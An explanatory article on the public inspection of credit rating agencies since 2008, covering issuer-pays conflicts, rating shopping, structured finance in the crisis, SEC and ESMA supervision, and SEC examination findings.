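# Public inspection of credit rating agencies since 2008: SEC examinations, ESMA supervision and their effect on independence

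## Why rating agencies came under public inspection

A credit rating agency is a firm that publishes or sells graded opinions on how likely a borrower or security is to default. Most agencies earn most of their income from the borrowers they grade. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, governments in the United States and Europe concluded that agencies paid this way needed an outside inspector. Congress required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, to examine every registered agency each year. The European Union gave a new body, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), direct power to supervise and fine agencies. Both arrangements have now run for about fifteen years.

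### What a rating is and how a committee reaches one

Credit ratings are letter grades. The safest debt gets AAA, and the scale descends through AA, A, BBB and so on to D, with pluses and minuses in between. Each step is called a notch. The most important dividing line is BBB-minus (Baa3 in the notation of Moody's, one of the two largest agencies). Debt rated BBB-minus or higher is "investment grade", and debt rated lower is "speculative", or junk. A rating covers only default risk, so a AAA bond can still be a poor purchase if its price is too high.

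Registered agencies had about 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, according to SEC staff. More than three quarters of them were on government securities, probably because American towns and states issue so many separate bonds. Moody's rated $6 trillion of debt in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

Investors use ratings because checking thousands of borrowers themselves would cost too much. Many also have little choice, because investment contracts and pension fund guidelines often require ratings from named agencies. Some bond indices include only securities that particular agencies have rated, and insurers use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold.

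A committee decides each rating. A lead analyst first collects accounts, forecasts and sometimes confidential information from the issuer (the borrower or arranger seeking the rating), then applies the agency's methodology, its published rules for turning information into a rating. For many securities the methodology includes a statistical model. The analyst recommends a grade to the committee, whose members question the assumptions and vote. The issuer usually learns the outcome shortly before publication and can correct factual errors or ask the committee to reconsider. After publication the agency monitors the borrower and may raise or lower the grade. Much of this process depends on judgement about which assumptions to use in the model, how far to depart from its result, and when to reopen an old rating. A committee could therefore favour a client without breaking any written rule.

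### Who pays, and who chooses

John Moody published his first manual of railroad ratings in 1909, and for about six decades the agencies sold such manuals to investors by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, according to *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014). The paper suggests that photocopiers may have forced the change, since one subscriber could now copy a manual for many others.

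Under this issuer-pays model, anyone can see a published rating for free, and the issuer has a reason to share its financial records with the agency. The drawback is that the issuer wants a high grade and can take its next deal to another agency. Agencies have traditionally answered that inflating grades would destroy their reputation and their business, because investors will ignore grades they do not trust. This argument is fairly convincing when many issuers each bring in a small share of revenue and mistakes come to light quickly. It is weaker when a handful of banks bring in much of the business, or when investors have to use the ratings whether they trust them or not.

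Rating shopping, in which an issuer seeks several opinions and uses the most favourable, also inflates ratings, and it can do so even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently rate the same bond, and each is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high. Each agency is right on average, but at least one of the three errs upward in 19 cases out of 27, and all three err downward in only one. If the issuer publishes only the best of the three ratings, the published rating is on average two-thirds of a notch too high.

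### How regulation created a captive market

Issuers might have ignored the agencies if regulators had not written ratings into law. In 1936 the US Treasury barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC made the capital that securities firms must hold depend on the ratings of the bonds they owned. To stop firms from setting up lenient agencies of their own, the SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. Moody's, S&P and Fitch received that status at once. The SEC never defined the term, and the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) sums up its approach as "we know it when we see it". Only four more agencies received the status over the next 25 years, and mergers and acquisitions left just the original three.

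Behr and colleagues tested whether this captive market made ratings worse. They compared companies that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with companies it rated between July 1975 and December 1978, following both groups over the same years, to the end of 1987. Companies with the same grade defaulted more often if Moody's had assigned it after the new rules, which suggests that its standards had fallen. The gap was wider for small companies, whose failures do less damage to an agency's reputation. When the researchers repeated the test with false dates for the rule change, they found no similar effect. The study covers one agency and one rule change, so it cannot rule out every other change of the mid-1970s. But Moody's had begun charging issuers five years earlier, so that switch is unlikely to explain the decline, and guaranteed demand seems to have done separate harm to the quality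 of ratings.

The market has stayed concentrated. SEC staff found that the three large agencies held 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, and took 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023. Government bonds inflate their share of ratings. Among asset-backed securities, the three held about 67%, and two mid-sized rivals, DBRS and KBRA, held most of the rest. More competition would not necessarily make agencies more independent, because each new agency gives issuers another place to shop for a favorable rating.

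### Structured finance: how assumptions become AAA securities

The conflict was sharpest in structured finance, where a bank or other arranger pools loans and sells securities backed by the pool. The securities are divided into layers of different risk, called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom layer first and the top layer last.

*The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) shows the appeal of structured finance with an example from a book by Robert Pozen. An issuer pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays either $1 or nothing and has a 5% chance of default, and sells 100 ranked claims on the pool. The first claim pays $1 only if no mortgage defaults, the second pays if at most one defaults, and the tenth pays if at most nine do. If the defaults are independent, the tenth claim fails only 2.82% of the time, and every later claim is safer. The pool pays out the same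 total as before, and dividing it into claims only determines who takes the losses.

Suppose an agency gives its top rating to any claim with less than a 0.1% chance of failing. If defaults are independent, the fourteenth claim has about a 0.05% chance of failing, so it and every claim above it get the top rating, 87 of the 100 in total.

A more cautious agency also assumes that mortgages default 5% of the time on average, but it allows for a slump in house prices. It assumes a 19-in-20 chance of normal conditions, in which each mortgage has a 4% risk of default, and a 1-in-20 chance of a slump, in which each has a 24% risk. The fourteenth claim now fails about 5% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as before. Only claims from the thirty-fourth upward get the top rating, so the number of top-rated claims falls from 87 to 67.

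The arranger can sell top-rated claims for more than the rest, so the first agency's opinion is worth much more to it than the second's, and it will hire the first. Neither agency has lied, and they agree about the average mortgage. They disagree about a 1-in-20 event, and a few years of data could not show which agency is right.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford pointed out that cutting a pool of loans into layers amplifies any error in judging the loans. They argued that most such securities could earn high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and of how likely the loans were to default together. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reported that arrangers structured 70–85% of a typical deal as AAA. Regulation also increased demand for these securities, because an investor who could not legally buy risky corporate loans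 could buy the AAA layer of a pool made up entirely of them.

### What went wrong in 2007 and 2008

US issuance of private mortgage-backed securities reportedly grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. CDOs pool debts and divide them into layers. Many held mortgage-backed securities that had already been layered in the same way, so an error about house prices carried through both rounds of layering.

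The combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to figures that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee released in 2010. By early 2007, structured finance reportedly supplied 53% of Moody's revenue. The agencies had also acquired a kind of public role that no one had assigned them. Investors relied on their ratings, so in practice Moody's and S&P decided which mortgages Wall Street could repackage, as The New York Times pointed out in 2008.

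Mortgage defaults began to climb in 2006. A Senate investigation found that the agencies kept giving top ratings to mortgage securities for months after the housing market turned, then began mass downgrades in July 2007. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the investigators thought these downgrades were, perhaps more than any other single event, the immediate trigger of the crisis.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Moody's downgraded 885 structured finance tranches in 2006, by an average of 2.5 notches. Over 2007 and the first nine months of 2008 it downgraded 36,346, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA, and the average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches. CDOs built from asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of the write-downs that financial institutions worldwide had announced. Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch together lost more than $93 billion on them.

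### Corruption or error?

Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, charged that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis for money. The agencies' defenders say the agencies expected house prices to hold up, as did nearly everyone else, including respected forecasters who did not sell ratings.

The agencies can be partly defended. Their models relied on data from years when house prices had not fallen much, and fraud had corrupted some of the loan data. The agencies also rated corporate bonds during the same period, and were paid in the same way, without a comparable collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz gave anecdotal evidence that a main cause was heavy reliance on models that did not account for how a national downturn makes many borrowers default together.

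The same paper found signs of shopping. Layers with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if arrangers had used only the most lenient agency. Layers rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch. The paper played this down somewhat because more than 80% of layers had two or three ratings. That seems too generous to the agencies, because an arranger can choose the two most lenient of the three, and if the third relaxes its assumptions to win back business, all three ratings will agree and be too high.

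The comparison with corporate bonds is also weaker evidence in the agencies' favour than it first appears. Unlike a manufacturer, which cannot rebuild itself to suit a rating model, an arranger can add and drop loans until the model returns AAA. The Congressional Research Service notes that some arrangers worked backwards from the agencies' models in this way.

Commercial pressure and honest error are compatible explanations. An agency that noticed in 2005 that its analysis did not account for a slump, and corrected for it, would have cut its top-rated layers and lost deals to its rivals the same month. Commercial pressure could therefore have preserved a mistake that it did not cause. The distinction still matters for inspectors, because rules on conflicts of interest can address commercial pressure but do little about an honest error that the whole industry shares.

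### The laws

Congress passed the first US statute on rating agencies, the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, in September 2006, before the crash. The Act replaced the informal NRSRO designation with a registration system, required agencies to disclose their performance, conflicts and procedures, and gave the SEC authority to examine them. It also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methodologies behind them. SEC staff used the new authority almost immediately to examine three agencies during the mortgage collapse.

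Europe relied on a voluntary international code until September 2009, when the EU adopted Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009, the CRA Regulation. It made registration compulsory for agencies established in the EU and set binding rules on conflicts of interest. National authorities supervised the agencies at first. An amendment transferred supervision to ESMA in July 2011, making rating agencies the first financial firms directly supervised by an EU-wide markets authority. Later changes addressed market concentration, but only mildly. An issuer that wants two or more ratings must now consider hiring an agency with less than 10% of the EU market and must record its decision if it does not hire one, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site.

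In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC. The Act required annual examinations of every registered agency and a public summary of the findings. It also required at least half of each agency's board to be independent directors. The SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies*, a summary of the reforms, lists further duties, including rules to keep sales and marketing separate from ratings and "look-back" reviews of an analyst's work when the analyst leaves.

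Dodd-Frank contained two more radical ideas, but neither was fully carried out. Congress told the SEC to study a system that would take the choice of agency away from issuers by assigning agencies to structured finance deals at random. SEC staff reported in 2012 that this might reduce the conflict of interest but that issuers could still buy extra ratings elsewhere, and the SEC took it no further. The act also exposed agencies to lawsuits over ratings that appeared in offering documents. The three large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings there, which threatened to shut down the market for asset-backed securities. The SEC therefore suspended the requirement to include ratings, and the suspension was still in force in 2024. Because issuers still paid the agencies and the liability provision had been weakened, much of the work of keeping agencies honest fell to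 inspection.

### Three ways to measure independence

Whether inspection has kept rating agencies independent depends on what "independence" means. Three meanings can be measured, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The narrowest sense of independence is compliance with conflict-of-interest rules. These rules require an agency to keep its sales staff away from its analysts, stop analysts from owning the securities they rate, and record complaints. Inspectors can check compliance from the agency's files, and their reports are the main evidence of it.

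Independence also means that no one bends a particular rating to win or keep business. The evidence on this comes from emails, committee records and testimony, and is often ambiguous. In their 2024 examinations, SEC staff found that a senior employee involved in sales at one agency had also taken part in determining ratings. The agency denied that the employee's message to an analyst was an attempt at influence, but conceded that it could look like one.

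The most demanding meaning is the absence of bias: no statistical link between ratings and the business at stake once credit risk is held constant. A researcher can write it as a simple equation:

rating = *a* + *b* × (credit risk) + *c* × (business at stake) + error

Ratings are independent in this sense if *c* is zero. If two equally risky issuers get different grades because one brings in more fees, *c* is not zero, even if no email mentions the fees. This is hard to test because nobody observes credit risk directly. Researchers have to infer it from later defaults, market prices or other raters' opinions, and large clients may be safer in ways the data don't show.

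An agency can improve its compliance a great deal without becoming less biased. The most basic reason is that bias may lie in the agency's methodology, and the 2006 prohibition in US law keeps the SEC's staff from assessing whether a methodology is any good. They can check whether the agency followed it. The lenient agency in the mortgage example could therefore pass by applying its no-slump assumption to every deal and documenting each step. The staff say that registration is no "seal of approval". EU law likewise forbids ESMA to interfere with the content of ratings or methodologies.

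Analysts who are kept out of fee negotiations still have a fairly good idea of who the big clients are. They can read about lost market share in the trade press, and their managers set the budgets. Many of the breaches that inspectors find also have little to do with bias. In the 2024 examinations, inspectors found disclosure items in the wrong order and two complaints missing from a log. Fixing these is worthwhile, but it would not be expected to change *c*.

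Ratings shopping is the hardest case for an inspector, because an examination of any one agency's files would find nothing wrong. In the example of the three honest agencies, no one breaks a rule or pressures an analyst, yet the published rating is two-thirds of a notch too high because the issuer chooses which opinion to use.

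## How the SEC and ESMA inspect rating agencies

The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings (OCR) examines rating agencies every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and leaves their names out of its public summary. ESMA's supervisors monitor the agencies continuously rather than through a fixed annual examination, and investigate where the risks look greatest. An agency's failings normally become public only if the case ends in a formal decision, which names the agency.

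### Getting registered

Any firm in the United States may sell credit ratings without registering, but only a registered agency may issue them as a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). An agency registers separately for each of five classes of borrower: financial institutions, insurance companies, corporate issuers, issuers of asset-backed securities, and governments. For each class it needs certificates from at least two large institutional investors that have used its ratings for the past three years, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026).

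The SEC has 90 days to register an applicant or open proceedings to decide whether to refuse. It must register an agency that meets the formal requirements unless the agency lacks the money and management to produce ratings consistently "with integrity" and to follow its own procedures, or the SEC would already have grounds to suspend or revoke the new registration. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, and the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* shows that an eleventh joined them in January 2026.

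Registration is compulsory in the EU. ESMA first checks that the application is complete, then that the agency complies with the CRA Regulation, including its rules on governance, conflicts of interest and methodologies. Registration is not an endorsement in the EU either, and agencies may not present it as one. In 2025 ESMA fined Modefinance for using ESMA's name in a way that suggested it approved of the agency's ratings.

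### An SEC examination from start to finish

The 2024 examinations ran from late 2023 to late September 2024 and mainly covered the agencies' conduct in 2023. The public report followed in January 2025, so a breach in January 2023 could take two years to become public.

Congress fixed the agenda. Every examination must review eight areas:

- whether the agency conducts its business in line with its own policies, procedures and rating methodologies
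- how it manages conflicts of interest
- how it implements its ethics policies
- its internal supervisory controls
- its governance
- the activities of its designated compliance officer, the employee responsible for keeping the agency within the law
- how it processes complaints
- its policies on what former staff do after they leave

Staff also check compliance with the SEC's own detailed rules for agencies. The items they check almost all concern how an agency runs itself and do not include the accuracy of its ratings.

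Within those eight areas, staff decide what to examine most closely by assessing the risks at each agency. They consider earlier examination findings, the agency's filings and disclosures, weaknesses it has admitted, tips and complaints to the SEC, and how much damage a failure of its controls would do. Between examinations, they talk to the agencies and read trade publications and academic papers.

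SEC staff singled out commercial property as one of the risks for 2024. Lenders had made many of the loans behind commercial mortgage securities in 2013 and 2014, when credit was easier, and large final payments were now coming due. Interest rates had risen and remote work had emptied offices, so some borrowers would struggle to refinance. Rating agencies may be tempted to delay downgrades that would annoy their clients. Staff therefore checked whether certain agencies were following their methodologies and their rules for monitoring existing ratings in that sector.

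Staff then request records, and agencies must hand over complete and current copies. Agencies do not always comply. In 2024 one small agency wrote a summary report for the examiners instead of producing the model outputs it had used.

Staff then choose which rating decisions and files to read, weighting their choice by risk. They consider how much of the market and of the agency's business a type of security makes up, how active the agency is in rating it, and how likely investors would be to suffer if the agency had not followed its methodology. A purely random sample could easily miss a rare abuse. If managers had pressured analysts in one rating out of every hundred, a random sample of 100 files would miss every case about 37% of the time.

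Choosing files because they look risky is a sensible way to find problems, but the results are a poor guide to how common breaches are among all the agency's ratings. The 2024 report also gives no sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate even the share of sampled files with problems.

Examiners can also interview analysts, which is sometimes the only way to understand a file. SEC rules require an agency to record why it gave an asset-backed security a rating materially different from the one its model implied, if the model was a substantial part of the rating process. One medium-sized agency had no such record and argued that its model had not been a substantial part of the process. Staff read the documents, interviewed the analysts who had worked on the rating, and concluded that the model had been a substantial part.

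The rule in that dispute matters for independence because a committee that wants to please a client can override the model, and a written reason gives an inspector a record to examine. But the inspector can object only if the reason is missing or the override broke the agency's own procedures. A weak reason is not a breach if it is written down and the agency's methodology allows the adjustment.

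### Findings, replies and follow-up

Examiners sometimes discuss possible findings with an agency during an examination, but they put the final findings in writing only after settling all of them. The agency then receives an examination summary letter with the findings and recommended remedies.

The public report uses two terms for what staff find. An essential finding is any apparent non-compliance with the federal securities laws or the SEC's rules for agencies, except for a clerical or ministerial error that is neither recurring nor significant. An essential finding is also a material regulatory deficiency if it involves conduct or a deficiency that could undermine the quality of a rating or impair the objectivity of the agency's rating process, or if it involves conduct that may be inconsistent with the anti-fraud provisions of those laws.

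Both definitions are broader than their names suggest. A minor error counts as an essential finding if it keeps happening. A material deficiency has to be something that could undermine a rating, so staff can identify one without showing that any rating was wrong. All findings are the staff's conclusions. The five-member Commission that heads the SEC has not adopted them, and no judge has heard the rating agency's side.

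The agency replies with a written plan. Staff discuss the plan with the agency by telephone and may request more documents. In the next year's examination, they check whether the agency has carried it out. Staff can reopen a recommendation they had marked as resolved, for instance to see whether a new control works in practice.

This follow-up seems to be one of the stronger parts of the system. Staff concluded in 2024 that agencies had appropriately addressed most earlier recommendations. One medium-sized agency discovered a violation after staff told it to start monitoring certain investment accounts it had been leaving out and to review the old statements. An analyst had sat on several rating committees while owning the issuer's securities, and some of those meetings took place after the new monitoring had begun.

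Inspection is weakest when an agency does not act on the findings. In 2022 staff found that a small agency did not appear to have gathered and analysed all the important facts before it issued a rating. After the 2023 examination they told the agency that its remedy was inadequate. By the end of the 2024 examination it had done nothing more.

Examiners cannot fine an agency, but they can refer a matter to the SEC's Division of Enforcement, which investigates and may bring a case before the Commission or a court. Findings can also count against an agency when it next asks the SEC for something, as happened to Egan-Jones, a small agency registered since 2007.

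The SEC revoked Egan-Jones's registration for asset-backed and government securities in January 2013 and allowed it to reapply after 18 months. Egan-Jones completed a new application in January 2026. Two months later the SEC opened proceedings to consider refusing it. The order cited doubts about the investors' certificates and about whether Egan-Jones had the resources to produce ratings with integrity, "particularly in light of findings" from past annual examinations. In August the SEC declined to register it in the two classes. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to be able to address any concerns and that its other registrations were unaffected. The SEC kept the written submissions under seal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the examination findings mattered. Still, the SEC's mention of them gives any agency that hopes to expand a good reason to take its summary letter seriously.

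### An ESMA case from start to finish

ESMA's supervisors use the reports and rating data that agencies must regularly send them, along with complaints and news from the market, to judge which agencies and activities carry the most risk. They may investigate a single agency or examine the same question at several. According to ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement*, they can request information, examine records, summon people for interviews and inspect an agency's premises. Often the matter ends with supervisors telling the agency what to put right.

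If supervisors find serious indications of a possible breach, the case goes to an independent investigating officer. *ESMA's enforcement powers* (Zelenko, 2025) describes the steps that follow, which resemble a trial more than an examination. The officer is usually an experienced lawyer from ESMA's enforcement unit, which Zelenko heads, and cannot have had any part in registering or supervising the agency. This rule is a safeguard because a supervisor who has dealt with an agency for years may be too friendly towards it, or too invested in a theory of what it did wrong.

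The officer has powers similar to the supervisors' and can collect more evidence. The officer then sends a first statement of findings to the agency, which has the right to see the file, use lawyers and respond. The agency usually responds in writing, though the officer can also hold a hearing. After considering the response, the officer sends a final statement and the whole file to ESMA's Board of Supervisors, whose voting members are the heads of the national markets regulators.

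The Board first checks that the file is complete. It then either closes the case or sends the agency its own initial findings, which gives the agency a second chance to respond. The officer takes no part in the Board's deliberations. If the Board decides that the agency has committed a breach, it must take at least one supervisory measure, such as issuing a public notice, ordering the agency to end the breach or withdrawing its registration. If the breach was negligent or intentional, the Board must also impose a fine, which it calculates using a formula in the regulation.

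ESMA publishes a notice of the outcome within ten working days. It also publishes the decision and its reasons, after giving the agency a chance to identify business secrets. The agency can appeal within three months to a Board of Appeal that ESMA shares with the EU's banking and insurance authorities. After that, it has two months to take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision.

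The separation between investigator and judge has made a difference at least once. ESMA found that several Nordic banks had issued credit ratings without being registered. In four of the cases, the investigating officer had not found negligence, but the Board of Supervisors did and fined the banks. All four appealed. The Board of Appeal held that ESMA had not established negligence and sent the decisions back, and in July 2019 ESMA replaced the fines with public notices. Because the officer's separate view was on file, the banks could see where the Board of Supervisors had gone further than the officer.

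However, the Board of Appeal reviews ESMA's decisions only on limited grounds. When the German agency Scope challenged a fine in 2020, the Board upheld ESMA's decision in full. It said its task was to check that ESMA had followed the procedure, given reasons, stated the facts accurately and avoided any manifest error or misuse of its powers. An agency whose only objection is that it disagrees with ESMA's expert judgement is therefore unlikely to win.

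Formal cases are rare. ESMA took 20 enforcement actions between 2014 and June 2025, including cases against trade repositories, the firms that store records of derivatives trades. It has never used its power to impose periodic penalty payments, which add up until a firm complies. A year without a case against a rating agency could mean that the agencies behaved well, or that supervisors settled problems privately or missed them. The SEC's annual summaries contain more information about ordinary failings but don't identify the agencies responsible.

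### Why inspectors cannot judge the ratings

Because of the 2006 ban on regulating the substance of ratings or methodologies, staff at the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings (OCR) do not assess the quality of either, in examinations or in any of their other work.

Examiners can still review some aspects of methodologies. SEC rules require an agency's board to approve its methodologies, and examiners check that it did. In 2024 they also looked at how agencies develop their models and validate them by testing predictions against what happened. But each agency decides what validation to do, so staff can criticise it for skipping a test its own policy requires but have much less basis for criticism if that policy requires very little.

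There is a reasonable case for the ban. Investors might treat a rating as government-guaranteed if a regulator had approved the method behind it. Agencies would also have a strong incentive to adopt the regulator's preferred method, so a single official mistake about house prices would affect every rating at once. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because agencies rate their debt. If a regulator could rewrite the methodology, a finance ministry facing a downgrade would have a motive to influence it.

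Because of the ban, someone else has to judge whether the ratings are any good, and many users of ratings have not been doing so. US insurance regulators, for example, accept ratings from agencies on the strength of SEC registration alone when they set insurers' capital requirements. Many of these are now private ratings, which an agency gives only to the client or to chosen investors, so nobody outside the deal can compare them with the price of the bond or with another analyst's opinion. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body, found that small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments.

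The NAIC has begun to fill the gap. In August 2024 it adopted a process for deciding whether a rating is a reasonable assessment of an investment's risk and, if not, replacing the rating with its own analysts' opinion. In November 2024 it asked for bids to design a wider programme of checks on the agencies, to reduce what it called "blind reliance" on their ratings.

Dodd-Frank also gave the SEC a narrow way to take accuracy into account. The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. In making that decision, it must consider whether the agency's ratings in that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period. This power addresses persistent failure, so it would not help an examiner who suspects that recent ratings were too generous.

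### What the European rule adds

The EU's similar ban, in Article 23 of the CRA Regulation, binds ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities. But Article 8 requires every agency to use methodologies that are rigorous, systematic, continuous and subject to validation based on historical experience, including back-testing. Back-testing means running a methodology on past data to see how well it would have predicted defaults.

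Together, the two articles let ESMA test much more than whether an agency follows its own rules. ESMA can ask whether a methodology accounts for the factors the agency itself considers important, and whether analysts apply it in the same way to every issuer. It can also request back-test results and, if AA bonds have been defaulting more often than A bonds, ask what the agency did about it. But it cannot tell the agency which default rate to assume or which rating to give.

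In practice, supervisors struggle to check whether a methodology is rigorous without appearing to interfere with its content. To judge rigor, they must form some view of what a good methodology would look like, and an agency can always reply that this is interference.

Validation is also weakest where the last crisis did the most damage. The lenient agency in the earlier mortgage example assumed a 5% default rate and no risk of a national slump, when in fact 4% of mortgages default in normal times and 24% in a slump. If each year's mortgages face a separate 1-in-20 chance of a slump, ten years of records would contain no slump about 60% of the time. A back-test on those records would show defaults of around 4%, making the agency's 5% assumption look slightly too strict. A supervisor could insist that the agency also test its model against a hypothetical slump, but the law leaves assumptions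 such as the slump's severity to the agency.

ESMA's sanctions show little sign that it has used the validation requirement aggressively. The case closest to the content of a methodology is the one Scope appealed, which concerned its 2015 methodology for covered bonds (bonds that a bank issues against a pool of its own loans). ESMA found breaches in how systematically Scope had applied the methodology and in how it had revised it. An SEC examiner could also have raised the first of these. ESMA lists no breach for using a methodology that performed badly in back-tests. Supervisors may still have pressed agencies on this privately, and an agency that expects to show its back-tests to a supervisor has some reason to improve them first.

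### How the two systems compare

| | SEC | ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Examines every registered agency at least once a year | Supervises continuously and investigates according to risk |
| Are agencies named? | Not in the annual summary of findings; enforcement orders name them | Yes, in published decisions |
| Who pays? | Congress funds the SEC, which offsets the cost with fees on securities trades | The agencies pay fees to ESMA |
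| Who decides on sanctions? | The Commission or a court, in cases that the Division of Enforcement brings | The Board of Supervisors, on the investigating officer's file |
| Main sanctions | Censure, fines, limits on business, suspension or revocation of registration | Public notice, order to end the breach, fines, withdrawal of registration |
| Tests of methodology | Whether the agency follows its own procedures and the SEC's procedural rules | The same kind of check, and whether the methodology is rigorous, systematic and validated |

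Rating agencies pay ESMA to supervise them, much as issuers pay agencies to rate them. The resemblance is fairly superficial, because an agency that dislikes ESMA's conclusions cannot withhold the fee or hire a different supervisor for its EU business. Paying for an opinion distorts it mostly because the client can choose who gives it. The SEC's funding has a different weakness, which is that Congress can cut it if lawmakers dislike the SEC's work.

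The three largest agencies operate on both sides of the Atlantic, often with the same methodologies, so their regulators also share information through a supervisory college for each agency. The SEC chairs the college for S&P, ESMA the one for Fitch, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority the one for Moody's. Each college held periodic discussions during 2024. The colleges make it harder for an agency to give regulators in different countries different accounts of the same problem, but they cannot impose sanctions.

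### Who checks the inspectors

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, examined ESMA's supervision of rating agencies in 2015. It concluded that ESMA had laid good foundations in a short time but that its rules and guidelines were still incomplete. Among other things, it recommended that ESMA keep better records of how it assessed methodologies at registration and examine agencies' handling of conflicts of interest in a more structured way. These criticisms date from ESMA's fourth year as supervisor and may no longer apply.

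In the United States, Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to assess its supervisory controls and staff procedures every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review that work at least every three years. Its latest review, *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), covers the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings (OCR) and three much larger divisions.

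By 2025 the SEC had submitted 14 annual reports on its own controls and procedures, and it declared them effective in every one. In fiscal year 2024 it tested 58 controls across the four units, including 15 at the OCR, and all passed.

The GAO found that the SEC's general approach met federal standards, but some individual tests were weak. At the Division of Enforcement, which receives the OCR's referrals, 11 of 25 controls had no specific, measurable standard for passing. One control generally required each investigation to have a written plan. The evaluator found no plan in the case system for 41 of the 45 investigations sampled, but accepted other notes instead and passed the control.

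The criticisms of the OCR were milder. The office reviews its examination manual every year, and its managers and staff meet after each round of examinations to discuss what went wrong. But its written plan for assessing its own procedures did not cover how to define the procedures' objectives, evaluate the procedures with data, or document the results. Experienced staff knew how to do the assessment without written guidance, but the GAO worried about what would happen when they left. The SEC agreed to update the plan.

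The GAO's review has much the same limit as the OCR's examinations. The GAO checked whether the OCR has sound procedures and follows them, which is also what the OCR checks at the agencies. An office could do well on that test even if its examiners read the wrong files or missed the most important conflicts of interest. To detect such failures, an auditor would have to independently re-examine a sample of rating files and see what the first examiners overlooked.

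## What SEC examination reports have found since 2008

SEC staff published one summary of their rating agency examinations in 2008 and have published fifteen more since Dodd-Frank made the examinations annual, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The summaries describe much the same failings throughout, with agencies departing from their own methodologies, keeping poor records of their reasons, and not adequately separating rating decisions from salespeople and personal investments. Fewer agencies seem to commit the most common breaches now than in 2013. But the reports are hard to compare from year to year, and outsiders cannot track any one agency because staff leave out the names.

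### The early reports

The 2008 report covered Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which SEC staff had begun to examine in August 2007. According to GlobalCapital's *SEC Details Rating Agency Problems In Report*, it described problems with the agencies' procedures in the lead-up to the subprime meltdown. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. Analysts sometimes departed from their models' results without recording why. All three agencies restricted analysts from discussing fees with issuers but still allowed some key participants in the rating process to do so. Staff also quoted an analyst at an unnamed agency who believed that its model missed half the risk in one deal, and who wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

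Emails like hers are some of the best evidence on whether anyone distorted a particular rating, but SEC staff quoted none in their summary of the 2024 examinations.

The first annual report under Dodd-Frank followed in September 2011 and covered ten agencies. Staff found apparent failures "in some instances" to follow methodologies, make accurate and timely disclosures, control the rating process and manage conflicts of interest, according to CU Times' *SEC Identifies Credit Rating Agency Weak Spots* (2011). That wording does not show how many ratings were affected. The SEC had not classified any of the findings as a material regulatory deficiency.

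The December 2013 report is more useful because staff counted the agencies that had each problem. Ten agencies were registered at the time. Six of them, one large and five smaller, had not followed their own methodologies in determining ratings, Carrier Management (2013) reported. Four smaller agencies had failed to separate their analysts from the business side. Nine agencies, including all three large ones, had not kept adequate records of their rating actions.

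These figures count agencies, so an agency with one bad file counts the same as one with hundreds. Still, they show that poor record-keeping was nearly universal three years after Dodd-Frank, while only smaller agencies failed to separate sales from analysis. Separation was probably harder for them because a firm with a few dozen employees may need its most senior people both to win clients and to supervise analysts.

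### The 2024 examinations

The 2024 examinations show in detail what examiners find in a mature system, although staff published a report on the 2025 examinations in April 2026. The SEC (2025) reported 25 numbered findings from the 2024 round, at eight of the ten registered agencies. The three large agencies had seven findings between them, two medium-sized agencies had eight, and three small agencies had ten. The other two agencies, one medium-sized and one small, had none. Staff classed three of the 25 findings as material regulatory deficiencies.

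Sorted by subject, the findings look like this:

| Subject | Findings | Agencies concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Records of rating decisions, or records that examiners requested | 4 | 1 large, 1 medium, 1 small |
| Handling of complaints | 3 | 2 medium, 1 small |
| Protection of confidential information | 3 | 1 large, 1 medium |
| Public disclosures | 3 | 1 large, 2 small |
| Methodology not applied in full | 2 | 1 medium |
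| Approval or correction of methodologies | 2 | 1 large, 1 medium |
| Surveillance of existing ratings | 2 | 1 small |
| Ownership of securities | 2 | 1 large |
| Sales influence on ratings | 1 | 1 small |
| Other controls on conflicts of interest | 2 | 1 small |
| Board review of pay | 1 | 1 small |

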